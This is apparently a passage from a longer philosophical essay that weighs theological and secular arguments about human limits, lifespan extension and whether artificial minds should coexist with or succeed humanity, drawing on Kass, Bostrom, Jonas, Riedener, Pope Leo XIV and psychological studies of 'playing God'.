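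A defender of human limits could draw the line by purpose, allowing doctors to treat any disease but forbidding anyone to try to abolish death. This would permit all ordinary medicine but do little to limit lifespan, since a doctor who cured cancer, then heart disease, then dementia would lengthen life just as effectively without aiming at immortality. *From Death Unto Life* calls the tension between accepting death nobly and accepting the best of modern medicine "intractable", and notes the irony that the techniques that postpone death have also produced a movement for choosing it.

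First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) raises a further difficulty for Kass's side. People accept death at the end of a long life partly because they have no alternative. If doctors could stop ageing, a person who thought it right to die at ninety would have to refuse treatment, and hardly anybody accepts his own annihilation when he could avoid it. People could then have the good Kass sees in mortality only if the technique did not exist. Somebody would have to prevent its discovery on everyone's behalf, for the sake of a blessing that most people don't recognise and that Kass expected to persuade few of them to see.

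### The dragon

In Bostrom's (2002) *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a dragon that nobody can hurt demands ten thousand people every evening. The king builds a railway to bring the victims, always the old, and managing the tribute takes up a seventh of the economy. Spiritual men promise another life without dragons, and others argue that the dragon has a place in the natural order and keeps the population down. When engineers eventually propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality calls the plan presumptuous and debasing, but the people side with a small boy who shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build, and by then the dragon is eating a hundred thousand people a day. After the dragon falls, the king weeps because they did not start sooner.

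In an afterword, Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that because ageing is like the dragon in every respect that matters morally, we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants longer *healthy* lives and sees no point in adding years of debility. By his count, ageing kills about seventy people a minute, or about a hundred thousand a day, as many as the dragon does.

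Bostrom had Kass in mind when he wrote the adviser's lines. The adviser's statement that "the finitude of human life is a blessing for every individual" repeats the Jerusalem lecture almost word for word. Bostrom says he took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from real people, and his note cites Kass (2003), a different essay, written when Kass chaired the President's Council on Bioethics. Like Kass, the adviser is a "highly decorated" appointee of his country's leader.

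Critics can object to comparing ageing to the dragon because the dragon is an outside enemy, whereas ageing is something our own bodies do, so stopping it would change people in a way that killing the dragon does not. But cancer is also something our own bodies do, and nobody defends it for that reason.

Kass's more interesting reply is that the old people in the fable are as vigorous as the young, so the dragon takes them in their prime, whereas real ageing prepares people for death. He quotes Montaigne, who noticed that he clung to life less as illness took away its pleasures, and thought that nature leads us down a gentle slope so that the last step is short. This explains why the deaths in the fable are so shocking, but it is a weak defence of ageing. Bostrom's dragon also shuts some of its victims inside the mountain to wither for months or years before it eats them, which is no kinder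 than eating them at once.

Bostrom's fable is weaker on what happens afterwards. He concedes that the survivors may have to have children later and less often, or find room in space, but he leaves them to work it out. One possible result is Jonas's town with eighty births a year. The living themselves would suffer from this, because they would grow old in experience, if not in body, among others to whom little was new.

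It also helps Bostrom's case that his king is good. The king starts out frivolous, but he sells his summer castle, sleeps on the factory floor and begs forgiveness from a man whose father he could not save. The fable has no wicked king who would rule forever once the dragon is dead. Ambrose's argument is about such people, and about the smaller vices that everyone else would keep forever. It is a reason to want good institutions, and perhaps moral improvement, before ageing ends. Bostrom would ask how many deaths a day it is worth to wait for them, and Ambrose's admirers need an answer.

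A Christian has less reason to quarrel with the boy. Paul agreed that death, which the dragon represents, is bad, and Jesus wept at his friend's grave before he opened it. In Bostrom's story, a religious sage whom people respect for his devotion lets the boy come forward and says that the child is probably wiser than he is.

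## If limits are good for us, is it wrong to be succeeded?

A person can accept that limits are good for human beings and still see no reason to forbid machines that lack them. Kass and Barth defended a human life of limited length, which has no obvious bearing on what engineers may build. Pope Leo XIV, however, connects the two subjects in his encyclical. He praises what people learn through their limits, then lists good things these limited people have done, such as founding the Red Cross and abolishing slavery. He gives these achievements as the reason for his rule in paragraph 126 that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed.

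The simplest argument from limits to successors goes like this:

1. Certain limits, such as dependence, vulnerability and a life that ends, are good for human beings.
2. Superior successors would not have those limits.
3. So nobody should make superior successors.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because neither of the claims above it is about what people may make. It would follow if it were wrong to make any being that lacks something good for humans. But friendship is good for humans, trout don't have friends, and a trout farmer does nothing wrong by breeding trout. The argument needs a better premise, and the claim that successors would be free of limits is also doubtful.

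### Successors would have limits too

A mind running in a data centre would be as finite as we are, in the theologians' sense. It would depend on electricity, on chips that wear out and on whoever repaired them. Its knowledge would be limited, and it would owe its existence to makers it had not chosen. Bonhoeffer's limit at the centre, the moral claim other people have on us, would also apply to it once it met others.

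A defender of limits might answer that the limits in question are ageing and bodily vulnerability. *The desire to upload* (Villegas, 2023), a theological study of transhumanism, describes the hope of digital immortality, in which a computer stores copies of a person's mind and can restore it after damage. A mind with copies in ten cities would have much less to fear than a mountaineer, but its survival would still depend on others keeping the copies safe.

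Leo writes in paragraph 120 that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire. If that is true of every mind, a successor that could love could also suffer, and so would have one of the limits he values. One that could not suffer would be a poor heir, because it could not love. This is a reason to prefer successors that can love and suffer, but not a reason to reject all successors.

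### Good for humans, but for whom else?

The argument also assumes that what is good for us would be good for a different kind of being. Sleep is good for people, but a machine would be no worse off without it. Kass's worry about boredom depends on human appetites, and nobody pities angels for being immortal. Leo's complaint that a life without limits would not be human applies to an angel's life too, yet Christians do not think God did wrong in creating angels.

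The goods that come from human limits can still matter to the argument if only human lives contain them. When a nurse who was once gravely ill sits up with a frightened patient, part of what she gives him comes from having felt the same fear. Leo says in paragraph 119 that compassion and generosity find their place within our limits. If some forms of compassion and generosity exist only among creatures like us, they will disappear when we do, however well our successors live.

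The missing premise might then be that people should not end the only lives in which such goods exist. This is much more plausible than the premise about trout, but it changes the conclusion. It condemns replacing humans but allows people to make superior minds that live beside them. The nurse loses nothing merely because a cleverer being exists, though she may lose something if it takes over all the nursing.

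Even this premise can be challenged. Life in a medieval monastery or a whaling village also contained goods that existed nowhere else, and people have let many such ways of life disappear without doing wrong. The loss of something unique is a reason to hesitate, but a critic who wants to prohibit succession needs to say more about why human beings in particular should continue.

### Should a species make room?

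Jonas and others defend death partly because it makes room for the young. A successionist can extend this reasoning and argue that if each of us should accept death so that newcomers can have their turn, perhaps humanity should accept its own end for the sake of new kinds of mind. Moravec, who called intelligent machines our progeny, comes close to this argument.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) values newborns for their fresh eyes and for the "supply of otherness as such" that they bring. Artificial minds would also see the world with fresh eyes, and they would bring more otherness than any child.

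But humanity does not grow old the way a person does. A man of ninety has formed his habits and seen most of what he will see, while a child born this year is as new to the world as any child born in the Stone Age. Births already give the species the renewal that, according to the argument, its death would bring. When individuals die, they make room for others within a continuing human community. If that community ended, nobody in it would benefit from the room.

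Those who call mortality a blessing usually mean death after a full life, and humanity may still be very young. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, and notes an estimate that the earth could remain habitable for 1.75 billion years. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If an eighty-year life stood for Riedener's billion years, humanity would now be about nine days old. It doesn't look like a species in decline either, since the International Theological Commission points out that the world's population has tripled in seventy years.

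Transhumanists have their own difficulty with the species argument. According to Villegas, they use "deathism" to criticise any culture that normalises or excuses death. Someone who calls every person's death an outrage but welcomes the end of humanity seems to be a deathist about the species. They can consistently reply that only individuals matter and that a species is not a person who can die, but then they can no longer argue that humanity should accept its death as a wise old man accepts his.

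A duty to make room for successors would bind those successors too. According to Villegas, the transhumanist philosopher Max More expects no final form, so posthumans would keep changing into new forms. He also allows for several kinds of posthuman living at the same time, in which case new minds can arrive without the old ones leaving.

### Accepting an end and arranging one

Even if humanity should be ready to accept its end some day, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring that end about. An old man who refuses a last operation accepts his death, but he would be arranging it if he paid somebody to shoot him. Similarly, people facing an asteroid that nobody could stop might accept the end of humanity, well or badly, but a laboratory that builds minds to take humanity's place is arranging it.

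The successionist can rightly answer that parents don't arrange their own deaths by having children. Likewise, people who make a new mind aren't arranging humanity's end unless they intend the new minds to replace people.

Believers can add that only God may decide when humanity ends. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls humanity's power to destroy itself the antithesis of God's creation from nothing. Aquinas held that decisions over life and death belong to God alone, and Riedener thinks this covers actively preventing people from coming into existence. Read that broadly, the principle might also count against stopping engineers from making a new person. A follower of Aquinas would have to reply that God never appointed engineering as a way for persons to begin, which is hard to establish.

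The religious successionist can again reply that God may be acting through the engineers. Riedener has a good answer, though he gives it to people who think we need do nothing about extinction because God will prevent it. Any road accident may accord with God's will, but that doesn't excuse Christians from stopping at red lights and checking their brakes. Riedener also notes that the Book of Revelation places a great human war just before the end of the world, so Christians can't take the Bible as assurance that humans won't destroy themselves. Someone who builds a replacement for humanity therefore can't justify it by guessing that God intends it.

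### Who pays when humanity becomes a stage

In paragraph 117 Leo warns that people who treat the human being as something to be "perfected or surpassed" will find it easier to accept that some lives are "less useful, less desirable or less worthy". They may then justify "necessary sacrifices", and the most vulnerable will bear them.

This could be wrong as a prediction, since a successionist could run a good hospice. But the point can be made without predicting anyone's behaviour. If successors should inherit the earth because they are more capable, then a being's claim depends on its capability, and a brilliant physicist has a better claim than a woman with dementia. If the claim depends instead on being conscious, as in the view that we should step aside for conscious machines, then the woman with dementia has it, and so does everyone else now alive. Consciousness would then be a reason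 for the machines to live alongside us, not to replace us.

A successionist could avoid both results by saying that no individual counts for less, but that the world would contain more good if successors used its resources. This familiar utilitarian view is also the kind of reasoning Leo has in mind when he speaks of a "supposed optimization of the species", because people who need a great deal of care would be the first to look like a poor use of resources.

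### "Never be replaced or surpassed"

Leo uses "surpass" in a narrow sense. In paragraph 115 he criticises those who see progress as "surpassing the human condition", and in 116 he describes a posthumanism that expects humanity to pass into a new evolutionary stage. In this sense, humanity is surpassed when people leave it behind as something they have finished with. Paragraph 126 therefore need not be read as forbidding any machine that is better than humans at anything, a rule that would exclude even pocket calculators.

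Other paragraphs support that reading. In 111 Leo tells developers that technological innovation can be a way to take part in God's act of creation. In 110 he asks people to reject the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", and in 113 he compares the worship of intelligence to an ecosystem in which one species expands at the expense of the rest. None of this forbids a superior machine that helps people without ruling them, but it does conflict with any plan to let the most intelligent beings take charge *because* they are the most intelligent.

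His reason for the rule in paragraph 126 is weaker than the rule itself. The good that people have done is impressive, but in paragraph 121 he quotes Viktor Frankl, who survived Auschwitz, on man as the being who invented its gas chambers and also the being who entered them praying. If humanity's claim to continue rested on its record, a successor with a cleaner record would have a better claim. The International Theological Commission gives a firmer reason in its second paragraph. People cannot lose their dignity by being outperformed if, as the Commission says, it is a free gift and not something they have built or acquired.

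In paragraph 9, the Commission describes modern development as swinging between the effort to improve people's living conditions and "dreams even of replacing humanity". In paragraph 16, it rejects replacement because Christ resolves the tension between the finite and the infinite in human life, and a substitute for humans cannot. An unbeliever can accept at least the second half of that reason. Replacing a troubled being with an untroubled one doesn't solve the first one's trouble, just as giving an insomniac's bed to a good sleeper doesn't cure the insomniac.

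Much of the Commission's criticism doesn't address being succeeded. Paragraph 22 describes a temptation to "create" ourselves beyond the limits of human nature, and to think of the individual's well-being in isolation. A person who builds successors and expects to die is doing neither. Dignity belongs to people who exist. It makes pushing them aside wrong, but it doesn't obviously require that there be more of them. If humanity ended because everyone freely stopped having children, whose dignity would that have violated? Riedener and Jonas both try to show that human beings must continue to exist.

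### Riedener's three arguments

Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich when he wrote the paper, asks what a follower of Aquinas should think about human extinction. He considers only extinction that humans cause and that happens before any non-human intelligence has superseded them. At the end he asks whether his conclusions would hold if an AI took our place, and leaves the question open. His three arguments give different answers.

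One argument that it is wrong rests on natural law, the idea that people can learn what God wants of them from the inclinations he gave them. Aquinas lists the inclinations to preserve oneself, which humans share with everything; to have and raise offspring, which they share with animals; and to know the truth about God, which belongs to reason. He was celibate himself, and held that the duty to have children falls on "the multitude", not on each person. But if humanity ended itself, we would all have failed in every part of our purpose, with no second chance.

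Successors would not repair this failure, because even if they knew more about God than we do, the human species would still have ended by its own act. The argument is not an objection to a superior mind that lives beside people who go on having children. Its weakness is its starting premise, since an unbeliever has no reason to treat an inclination as a command. Riedener also acknowledges that Paul seems to have thought it best for everyone to be celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought reproduction evil.

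Riedener's argument from humility is the closest to the usual charge of hubris. Aquinas calls pride the gravest sin and defines it as aiming at an excellence out of proportion to what one is. In most scenarios where humanity causes its own extinction, people die because they wrongly thought they could control a technology. They also in effect make a life-and-death decision for an enormous number of possible people, a hundred million billion if humanity would otherwise have lasted a billion years at roughly its present size.

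Deliberate replacement would involve the second of these but perhaps not the first, because the technology would have done exactly what its makers wanted. Coexistence is nearly the reverse, since its makers mean nobody any harm but may be overestimating their control. Aquinas's doctrine of double effect allows people to cause a harm they foresee but don't intend, if the good they seek is in proportion to it and they have no less harmful way of achieving that good. Riedener stresses that good intentions alone are not enough. A professor may not speed through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. By the same rule, people who built a superior helper without due care would do wrong even if it never hurt anybody.

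His remaining argument is that humans are the most valuable part of the physical world because they alone have minds that can know God, and so bear God's image. If bearing that image depends on intellect, a machine that truly understood might bear it too, and replacing humans would leave the world with something at least as valuable. But Riedener also reports Aquinas's view that the perfection of the universe depends on the variety of good things in it. A universe with both humans and better minds would then be more perfect than one with only the better minds. This suggests an answer to the question Riedener left open, in favour of coexistence.

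These arguments matter more for replacement than the better-known utilitarian one. By Riedener's calculation, a utilitarian who raised the chance of human survival by a millionth of a percentage point would do as much good as someone who saved a billion lives. But his figure leaves out non-human feeling. A utilitarian who counted it and expected happier successors could lose the whole reason for wanting humans to survive, while a Thomist would still have a reason.

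### Jonas's imperative

Jonas argued that modern technology had made human survival a moral question for the first time. Earlier moralists assumed there would be people and asked how they should behave. Kant's test, whether one could will the principle of one's action as a universal law, doesn't help here because it only rules out contradictions. One can suppose without contradiction that humanity will end, or that the present generation will secure its own happiness in a way that prevents later ones from existing.

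Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative and worded it four ways:

- act so that the effects are compatible with the "permanence of genuine human life"
- act so that they do not destroy the future possibility of such life
- do not compromise the conditions for an "indefinite continuation of humanity on earth"
- include the "future wholeness of Man" among the things you will.

All four wordings forbid replacement without forbidding superior minds as such. The words "genuine" and "wholeness" also rule out a form of coexistence that Riedener's natural-law argument might permit. If machines kept ten thousand humans fed and breeding in a reserve, the species would survive, but not in the way Jonas wanted.

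His reason for the rule applies more widely than the rule itself. He wanted to secure "the existence of mere candidates for a moral order", and a machine that could recognise a duty would seem to be a candidate. In 1972 he admitted that he was stuck on how to justify the imperative. He doubted whether any ethics could restrain such powers without a sense of the sacred, which he thought science had destroyed. But he also thought that ethics' need for religion was not enough to bring it back.

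Jonas later tried to justify the claim that humanity must continue. As *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs his argument, anybody who can bear responsibility must ensure that there will be others who can, so that responsibility does not vanish from the world. The duty is owed to the "Idea of Man" and not to particular future people, so Jonas doesn't have to explain how people who don't exist can have rights. He thought that humans must continue because "Man is the only being known to us who can have responsibility". But the phrase "known to us" leaves open the possibility that engineers could make another being that can bear responsibility, in which case humanity could end without responsibility ending.

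Jonas might have denied that engineers could make a successor with its own purposes. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, explains Jonas's example of a clock, which has a purpose only in the sense that its maker had one. Jonas contrasts the clock with a court of law, which people also made but which has its purpose in itself, because its judges pursue justice of their own accord. A successor that only carried out its makers' aims would be like the clock, but one that understood and cared about justice would be more like the court. Jonas's example gives no reason why such a being could not exist.

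Jonas's ranking of purposes could also undermine his conclusion. According to Tiarsmith, Jonas thinks all living things are good in themselves, but puts humans first because the freedom to choose one's ends is the highest form of purpose. If a successor had an even higher form of purpose, the same ranking would put it first. Jonas could reply that a being either has this freedom or lacks it. Humans and successors would then be equals, which is an argument for keeping both.

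Tiarsmith thinks that Jonas's argument fails but tries to rescue its conclusion. He argues that if any moral principle binds us, we must also preserve whatever that principle needs in order to apply, including humanity. But moral principles need only beings who can follow them, so this argument, like Jonas's, leaves open the possibility that those beings aren't human. Jonas's rule protects human beings more reliably than any of the arguments for it do.

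### A physician who knows more than any doctor

Suppose a group of hospitals commissions a machine that is better at medicine than any human. The machine proposes treatments and designs drugs, but doctors and patients decide what to do with its advice. An independent body can shut it down, and people go on marrying, having children and governing themselves.

Neither Leo's paragraph 126 nor the natural-law argument counts against this, since nobody is leaving humanity behind and the variety of good things has, if anything, increased. Jonas would ask whether the machine leaves people whole. He warned in 1972 that each time we use an impersonal mechanism in place of the human way of dealing with a human problem, we lose some of the dignity of being a self. That objection would apply to a machine that calmed grieving widows by adjusting their brains, but not to one that cured infections.

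Only the rule about due care remains. If a narrower program would find nearly as many cures with much less chance of escaping control, the hospitals should use that instead. If not, and the precautions are in proportion to the danger, they may build the machine. O'Donovan's objection to manufacturing persons would still apply if the machine turned out to be a person. But neither its superiority to human doctors nor the fact that limits are good for us is a reason to forbid it.

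### The last human child

Suppose a company makes artificial children. They are conscious, they are smarter and kinder than human children, and they grow up able to bear responsibility. Couples come to prefer them. Nobody kills or forces anyone. Human births decline for a century, and the last human being dies at ninety-six with her artificial grandchildren at her bedside.

Many ordinary moral principles barely apply here. No one's rights seem to have been violated, and a theory of what we owe future generations doesn't apply when no human generation follows. Tiarsmith points out a similar absurdity in theories that forbid us to leave our descendants a ruined world but would not forbid us to ruin it so thoroughly that we had no descendants. Jonas remarked that "the non-existent has no lobby", so even a unanimous vote would have left out the people with the most at stake, if people who will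 never exist can have a stake.

The outcome is wrong under Leo's rule and also under the natural-law argument, though no single couple need have done wrong, because the duty to continue the species belongs to humanity as a whole. It violates Jonas's four wordings too, although his reason does not rule it out. An unbeliever who accepts none of these can still use the premise that some goods exist only in human lives. That premise counts heavily against the company if it designed the children to replace human ones. Such a replacement is wrong, even though it is gentle, because the company would have set out to end those goods for everybody.

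If nobody intended humanity's replacement, and each couple preferred an artificial child, the same premise shows a great loss but not clearly a wrong. Aquinas would still have called it a failure, though perhaps one of sloth rather than pride. He describes sloth as a sorrow so heavy that people no longer want to do anything good, and a humanity that did not care enough to continue would fit that description better than it would resemble the builders of Babel.

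## Are these objections only attachment to the status quo?

Nobody alive has known a world in which humans were not the most capable beings on earth, and Sutton suspects that people resist succession largely because they are used to this arrangement. People do tend to prefer whatever they already have, and *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) collects some of the evidence. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave some students a decorated mug and others a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then let them swap. Chance should have left about half of them with the gift they liked less, but about 90 per cent kept what they had.

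The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which is not a mistake. A survey of electricity customers in California is harder to explain that way. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep what they had and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. The two groups are unlikely to have differed so much in how they felt about power cuts.

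Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate or irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. By including "inappropriate", they allow that some preferences for existing things may be reasonable.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord were arguing with people who think that making humans more intelligent would be bad on balance, even if the method were safe and cheap. Their test for these critics has four steps.

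1. Take a quantity, such as average intelligence, that somebody proposes to change and a critic wants to leave alone because she expects bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If she says no, ask why the present value is better than the values on either side of it.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The argument is that a quantity such as intelligence can take many values, but only a few of them can be local optima, meaning values better than those just above and below them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human beings were at one of those few, so a critic who believes they are should explain why.

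A critic may have a good reason to prefer the status quo. Natural selection has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Americans can refuse to adopt the metric system without thinking that inches are better, because changing over would cost so much. A critic may also fear that a small gain carries a risk of disaster, or hold that nobody owes anything to people who don't yet exist, including any cleverer people we might create. Bostrom and Ord think none of these answers works for intelligence. Evolution selected for having descendants in the Stone Age, not for living well now, and the burden of the change would come once while the benefits would last. On risk, they imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen music or poetry, so an uncertain change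 can bring unexpected benefits as well as harms.

The reversal test applies only to claims about consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some rules forbid an act whatever its results, and several of the theological objections appeal to such rules. A critic can pass the test by favoring a change in the opposite direction. Sandel seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass.

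Someone who opposes superior machines could pass the same way, by saying it would be better if today's machines were less capable, as many people believe. An opponent who is happy with today's machines but objects to more capable ones has more to explain.

### Poison in the water supply

Bostrom and Ord devised a stronger version, the double reversal test, for critics who appeal to risk or to the cost of change. They imagine that a poison nobody can remove has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Nearly everyone would say people should take it.

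Years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and, because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than they were at the start. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should put poison back into the water to stay as they are, which would be absurd. A population that had the therapy and is no longer exposed to the poison is in the same condition as one that had the therapy and was never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the result is good for the first population, there is a strong initial case that it is good for the second.

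We can apply the same method to artificial successors. Suppose a plague is about to kill everyone, and people build superior minds so that something of value will survive them. Then the plague dies out by itself. Few people would think it right to destroy the new minds to restore the old state of affairs, so by Bostrom and Ord's reasoning there would have been some reason to make them even without a plague. But nobody would think the surviving humans should now die off to complete the plan. The thought experiment therefore gives some support to living alongside artificial successors, but none to letting them replace us.

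Even the support for coexistence is weaker than it looks, because a person could reasonably keep something that turned out well and still think it had been reckless to try it. By the time the plague passed, people would have lived with the new minds for years and know how they behaved, whereas the builders had to act without knowing. Bostrom and Ord's townspeople similarly learn that the therapy is harmless before they have to decide whether to keep its effects.

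### How long should a life be?

Bostrom and Ord suggest applying their tests to the human lifespan, on which religious defenders of limits have taken their firmest positions. World life expectancy at birth has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, acknowledged the difficulty in its report *Beyond Therapy*, remarking that if too long a life might lose some of its worth, one could wonder "whether we have already gone too far" and should go back. The Council then said that it did not want shorter lives and did not regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there.

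Average life expectancy exaggerates how much the human lifespan has changed. The average was low in 1900 mainly because so many children died, and a person who survived childhood had a fair chance of growing old. The greatest ages have risen much less, and the longest reliably recorded life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122. A defender of limits can say that medicine has let far more people complete the human span without making it much longer. He therefore doesn't have to defend the 1900 average of 32, but he still has to say what is good about the span.

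A believer might take the figure from the Bible, though neither of the likely verses clearly sets a maximum. Psalm 90:10 gives seventy years, or eighty for the strong, and in Genesis 6:3 God says that human days shall be a hundred and twenty years. Reading the Genesis verse as a fixed maximum would give an answer that doesn't depend on how long people live now, and it would let doctors add almost fifty years to the world average. But Abraham later lives to 175 and Jacob to 147, and Augustine took the 120 years to be the time left before the Flood. The psalmist is lamenting that the years are full of trouble and soon gone, not setting a limit.

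Without such a text, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, see nothing special about "threescore and ten", because for most of history most people lived much less than forty years. Kass put the natural span at ninety instead of the traditional seventy. A critic would say that his idea of what is natural rose as people lived longer, much as Bostrom and Ord would predict.

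The argument about making room for the young gives defenders of limits a better chance of answering the reversal test. In the stable town of 80,000 people, cutting lives from eighty years to forty would double births to 2,000 a year, but few children would know their grandparents, and adults would have little time to teach what they had learned. Newcomers and experience are both good, and longer lives bring more experience but fewer newcomers, so the best length is probably somewhere between the extremes. This is the right kind of answer because it explains why both shorter and longer lives could be worse. It does not explain why the best length should be near eighty rather than sixty or a hundred and fifty.

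Bostrom and Ord also ask whether people should slow ageing if something in the environment were about to shorten their healthy lives. If so, and the danger later passed, leaving them with longer lives than before, should they take up heavy smoking to return to the old lifespan? Kass could hardly say yes. He could reply that he really objects to abolishing death, which is a much larger change. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. So a person can consistently welcome living to ninety-five and oppose living to a thousand, but will have trouble opposing each extra five years as it comes.

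### Smallpox and chloroform

People who distrust religious objections to technology often point to past examples. In July 1722, Edmund Massey preached a sermon in London against smallpox inoculation, in which a doctor infected a healthy person with matter from a smallpox sore to cause a milder case. His text was the verse in which Satan covers Job with boils. Massey argued that God sends diseases to test people's faith or punish their sins, and that nobody else has the right to inflict them. He called inoculation "a Diabolical Operation" and thought it would increase vice by removing a useful fear of disease.

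A year earlier, smallpox had reached Boston. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, knew about inoculation from Onesimus, a West African man he held as a slave, and from reports printed by the Royal Society. He urged the town's doctors to try it, and one of them, Zabdiel Boylston, did. Mather's father Increase, also a minister, published a defence of the practice as lawful. The leading opponent was a physician, William Douglass. Somebody threw a bomb through Cotton Mather's window. Of roughly 240 people inoculated, six died (about one in forty). Of nearly 6,000 who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, more than 800 died (about one in seven).

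Massey and the Mathers all believed in providence, so the doctrine did not settle the question. A believer could think that God had sent both the disease and the remedy.

Massey's main objection rested on a rule that doctors may treat a disease but must not cause one, although he is usually remembered as a man afraid of anything new. The rule would also have condemned inoculation in parts of Africa and the Ottoman Empire, where people had practised it for generations. His objection therefore meets all three conditions for a principled objection, but it was still wrong, because it assumed that someone who gives a mild disease to prevent a deadly one is usurping God's right to punish. The reversal test does count against his remark about vice. If fear of smallpox keeps people good, a deadlier smallpox would make them better, and he probably did not want one.

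The other favourite example is pain relief in childbirth. The Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson began using ether for it in January 1847 and chloroform that November. In Genesis 3:16 God tells Eve that she will bring forth children in sorrow, and according to the popular story the clergy denounced Simpson for defying this. He did publish a pamphlet answering religious objections. He argued that the Hebrew word translated as "sorrow" can mean toil, that God put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib, and that anyone who took the curse so strictly should also refuse to pull up the thorns God promises Adam in the same speech.

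In a 1983 article in *Annals of Science*, A. D. Farr reported finding hardly any religious opposition of this kind in the writings of the period. He concluded that the story was largely a myth that had grown out of Simpson's own pamphlet. Some individuals did have scruples, but these didn't amount to a campaign by the churches. Simpson said that clergymen had written to him privately, and Charles Meigs, an eminent obstetrician in Philadelphia, doubted that doctors should interfere with pains God had ordained.

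These cases show that a sincere, principled charge of overreach can be badly mistaken, but not how often this happens, because people collect the cases where the charge was wrong. In the early twentieth century many scientists and reformers wanted to sterilise people they considered unfit, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed it. The Catholic writer G. K. Chesterton attacked eugenics in a 1922 book, and Pope Pius XI condemned such sterilisation in 1930. Hardly anyone now accuses them of clinging to the past. A fair tally would have to include cases like this one, and nobody seems to have made one.

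The cases are also a poor guide to succession. Boylston could inoculate a few people and see how they did before inoculating more, and everyone involved wanted humanity to survive.

### Who dislikes playing God?

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, present what they believe are the first systematic experiments on the subject. They recruited Americans online. In most of the studies, people rated practices from 1 to 7 on how much they amounted to playing God, how morally acceptable they were, or both. Five studies measured each person's aversion to playing God using a seven-item questionnaire with statements such as "playing God is morally wrong".

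In the table, *r* measures how closely two ratings go together, and β measures how strongly one thing predicts another. Both are 0 when there is no relationship, and a minus sign means that one goes down as the other goes up. The letter *d* gives the size of a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Result |
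|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | Ratings of 19 scientific procedures for playing God and, by different people, for acceptability | *r* = −0.50 |
| 2 | 365 | The same two ratings by the same people | *r* = −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for autonomous military drones, −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate |
| 3 | 304 | Aversion score and funding for the US National Science Foundation | β = −0.30 |
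| 4 | 275 | Aversion score and real donations to stem cell research | β = −0.13 |
| 5 | 306 | Aversion score and real donations to a genetically modified rice over a rival charity | β = −0.13 |
| 6a | 494 | A new procedure and an established one with greater risks | New one more like playing God (*d* = 0.42) and less acceptable (*d* = 0.32) |
| 6b | 903 | The same comparison in science and in law | Same pattern in science (*d* = 0.32 and 0.33); in law no difference in playing God, and the new practice more acceptable (*d* = 0.29) |
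| 7 | 743 | Acceptability of the 19 procedures after people recalled someone playing God, or cooking a meal | 4.06 and 4.04 against 3.82 (*d* = 0.20) |

The donation results are fragile. Each person had only thirty cents to give, and Waytz and Young report that leaving out eleven unusually generous donors changes which results of the fourth study are statistically significant. In the fifth study, the relationship is no longer significant once they control for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

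Study 6a is the most relevant to succession. Waytz and Young told participants that the new procedure reduced the known risks of the old one. Participants still rated the new procedure as more like playing God and less acceptable, apparently because it was new. But the differences were small, about a quarter of a point or less on a seven-point scale, and both procedures scored below the midpoint for playing God.

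Waytz and Young deny that the aversion is mere resistance to change, because people approved of the new way of sentencing drug offenders more than the old one and didn't think it was any more like playing God. That shows people don't dislike novelty everywhere, but their dislike of it in science could still be a bias. A more charitable explanation is that people didn't believe what the researchers told them about the risks, since promoters of new procedures usually call them safe.

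Religion doesn't explain the aversion either. Waytz and Young found that religiosity and belief in God did not explain the link between seeing something as playing God and condemning it. Some people seem to give nature the authority that others give to God. Mizrahi quotes an American respondent to a 2018 survey who said that nature had selected species for extinction and that we have no right to bring them back and "play God". That reasoning would also count protecting the panda as playing God.

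Waytz and Young expect the same aversion to shape public opposition to artificial intelligence. Their closest test of this was the question about drones, and they did not ask about machines that might succeed humanity. Their participants were also ordinary Americans, so the results are weak evidence about the psychology of a theologian like Aquinas.

### Causes and reasons

Even if all these findings hold up, and many people condemn artificial successors because anything new and scientific makes them uneasy, it doesn't follow that successors are a good idea. A man may believe a bridge is unsafe because he is terrified of heights, but someone would still have to examine the bridge to find out whether he is right.

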